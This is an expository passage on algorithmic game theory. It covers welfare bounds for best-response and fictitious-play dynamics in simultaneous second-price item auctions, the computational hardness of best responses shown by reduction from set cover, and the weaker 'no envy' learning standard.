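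The bound depends on which best response a bidder picks. Many bids can be equally good in a second-price auction, including bids above the bidder's value that keep out rivals with higher values. Dütting and Kesselheim rule out overbidding by having each bidder choose the best bundle at current prices, divide its full value among its items as bids, and bid 0 on everything else. The division uses the additive valuation that gives the bundle its correct value, so nobody bids more for a set of items than it is worth to them.

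Their proof follows the sum of the highest bids on all items, here called *B*, through one rotation.

1. When a bidder updates, they could buy the bundle they would get in the optimal allocation. Their payoff is therefore at least the value of that bundle minus its current price.
2. The price of each item at that moment is at most its highest bid at the start of the rotation plus its highest bid at the end. A rival who has already updated won't change their bid before the end, and a rival who hasn't updated yet still has their bid from the start.
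3. The payoffs that the bidders have when they update add up to at most *B* at the end of the rotation.
4. Adding up over the bidders, the optimum is at most 2*B* at the end plus *B* at the start. Each update leaves *B* the same or raises it, so the optimum is at most 3*B* at the end.
5. Nobody overbids, so welfare is at least *B*, and hence at least a third of the optimum.

The constant can't be improved for this process. In Dütting and Kesselheim's example, three bidders each want one item. The first wants only item 1 and the third wants only item 3, each at a value of 1, while the second values every item at slightly more than 1 and likes item 3 best. The second bidder starts with a bid on item 1, so the first bidder stays out. The second then moves to item 3 before the third bidder updates, so the third stays out too. After one rotation, only item 3 goes to a bidder who values it, and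 welfare is about 1, compared with an optimum of about 3.

Welfare depends heavily on the order in which bidders update. If a randomly chosen bidder updates at each step, expected welfare is at least a tenth of the optimum after *n* steps. If an adversary chooses the order, welfare can stay near 1/(*n* − 1) of the optimum for exponentially many updates. In the basic construction, one bidder will take any of *n* − 1 items, while each of the others wants one particular item. The adversary lets the flexible bidder move to each item just before the bidder who wants it updates. Fictitious play produces a similar rotation without an adversary.

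The guarantee is also weaker for subadditive valuations, a wider class in which two bundles together are never worth more than the sum of their separate values. With *m* items, Dütting and Kesselheim guarantee only a share of order 1/log *m* of the optimal welfare. They also show that no process of this kind can guarantee much more at every step, as long as no bidder's bids add up to more than the whole set of items is worth to them.

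None of these bounds carries over to fictitious play. The proof requires the other bids to stay fixed while one bidder responds, but fictitious players all respond simultaneously to averages of past bids.

### When a best response is too hard to compute

With many items, bidders may be unable to carry out fictitious play. If there are ten possible bids for each of 20 items, a bidder has 10²⁰ lists of bids to choose from. *Learning in Auctions* (Daskalakis and Syrgkanis, 2015) proves that in simultaneous second-price auctions, finding a best response to the record of past bids is NP-hard, even for a bidder who wants only one item and values all of them equally. Computing the best response's payoff to within a small error is also hard.

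The proof uses the set cover problem, which asks for the smallest collection of sets that together contain every element. Suppose each item's price in each past round was either 1 or far too high. A moderate bid on an item would have won it in exactly the rounds when it was cheap. The bidder wants to win at least one item in every round, but each additional item costs money and adds no value. So the bidder needs the smallest group of items such that at least one was cheap in each round. Trial and error is enough for six rounds and four items, but no known method is fast in all cases with hundreds of each.

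Switching to a different no-regret rule doesn't solve the problem. Daskalakis and Syrgkanis conclude that no fast learning algorithm has vanishing regret in these auctions unless randomised algorithms can quickly solve every problem in NP, which most computer scientists doubt. Here "fast" means that both the running time and the number of rounds needed grow only polynomially with the number of items. If such an algorithm existed, one could feed it prices drawn at random from a record for which it is hard to compute how much the best fixed bids can earn, and its average payoff would reveal that amount. Daskalakis and Syrgkanis add that their techniques extend easily to first-price auctions.

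This result concerns the worst case. Some records are easy, such as those in the example with *n* items, where the bidders only have to find the item they have used least. Roughgarden and colleagues also point out that bidders might avoid the hard cases if someone designed their learning rules together. When each bidder can bid on only one item, the list of actions is short enough for standard methods. If three bidders with six possible actions each use exponential weights, the bound given earlier puts their average regret below 0.01 after about 72,000 rounds. The faster welfare bound of Foster and colleagues also covers item auctions.

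For larger auctions, Daskalakis and Syrgkanis propose a weaker standard called "no envy". A bidder has no envy if they do at least as well, on average, as they would have done by buying the best fixed bundle in every round at its average price. In second-price auctions, no envy is easier to achieve than no regret, and it still guarantees half the optimal welfare if all bidders have complement-free valuations.

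The algorithm for reaching this standard is close to fictitious play. In each round, the bidder adds one randomly drawn, invented list of prices to the record, then picks the bundle that would be best at the resulting average prices. This requires finding the best bundle at given prices, which is often much easier than finding the best list of bids. Over *T* rounds, the invented prices are of order √*T*, large enough to make the bidder's choice unpredictable but small enough to become negligible on average. Any remaining envy per round shrinks like 1/√*T*, whatever the other bidders do.
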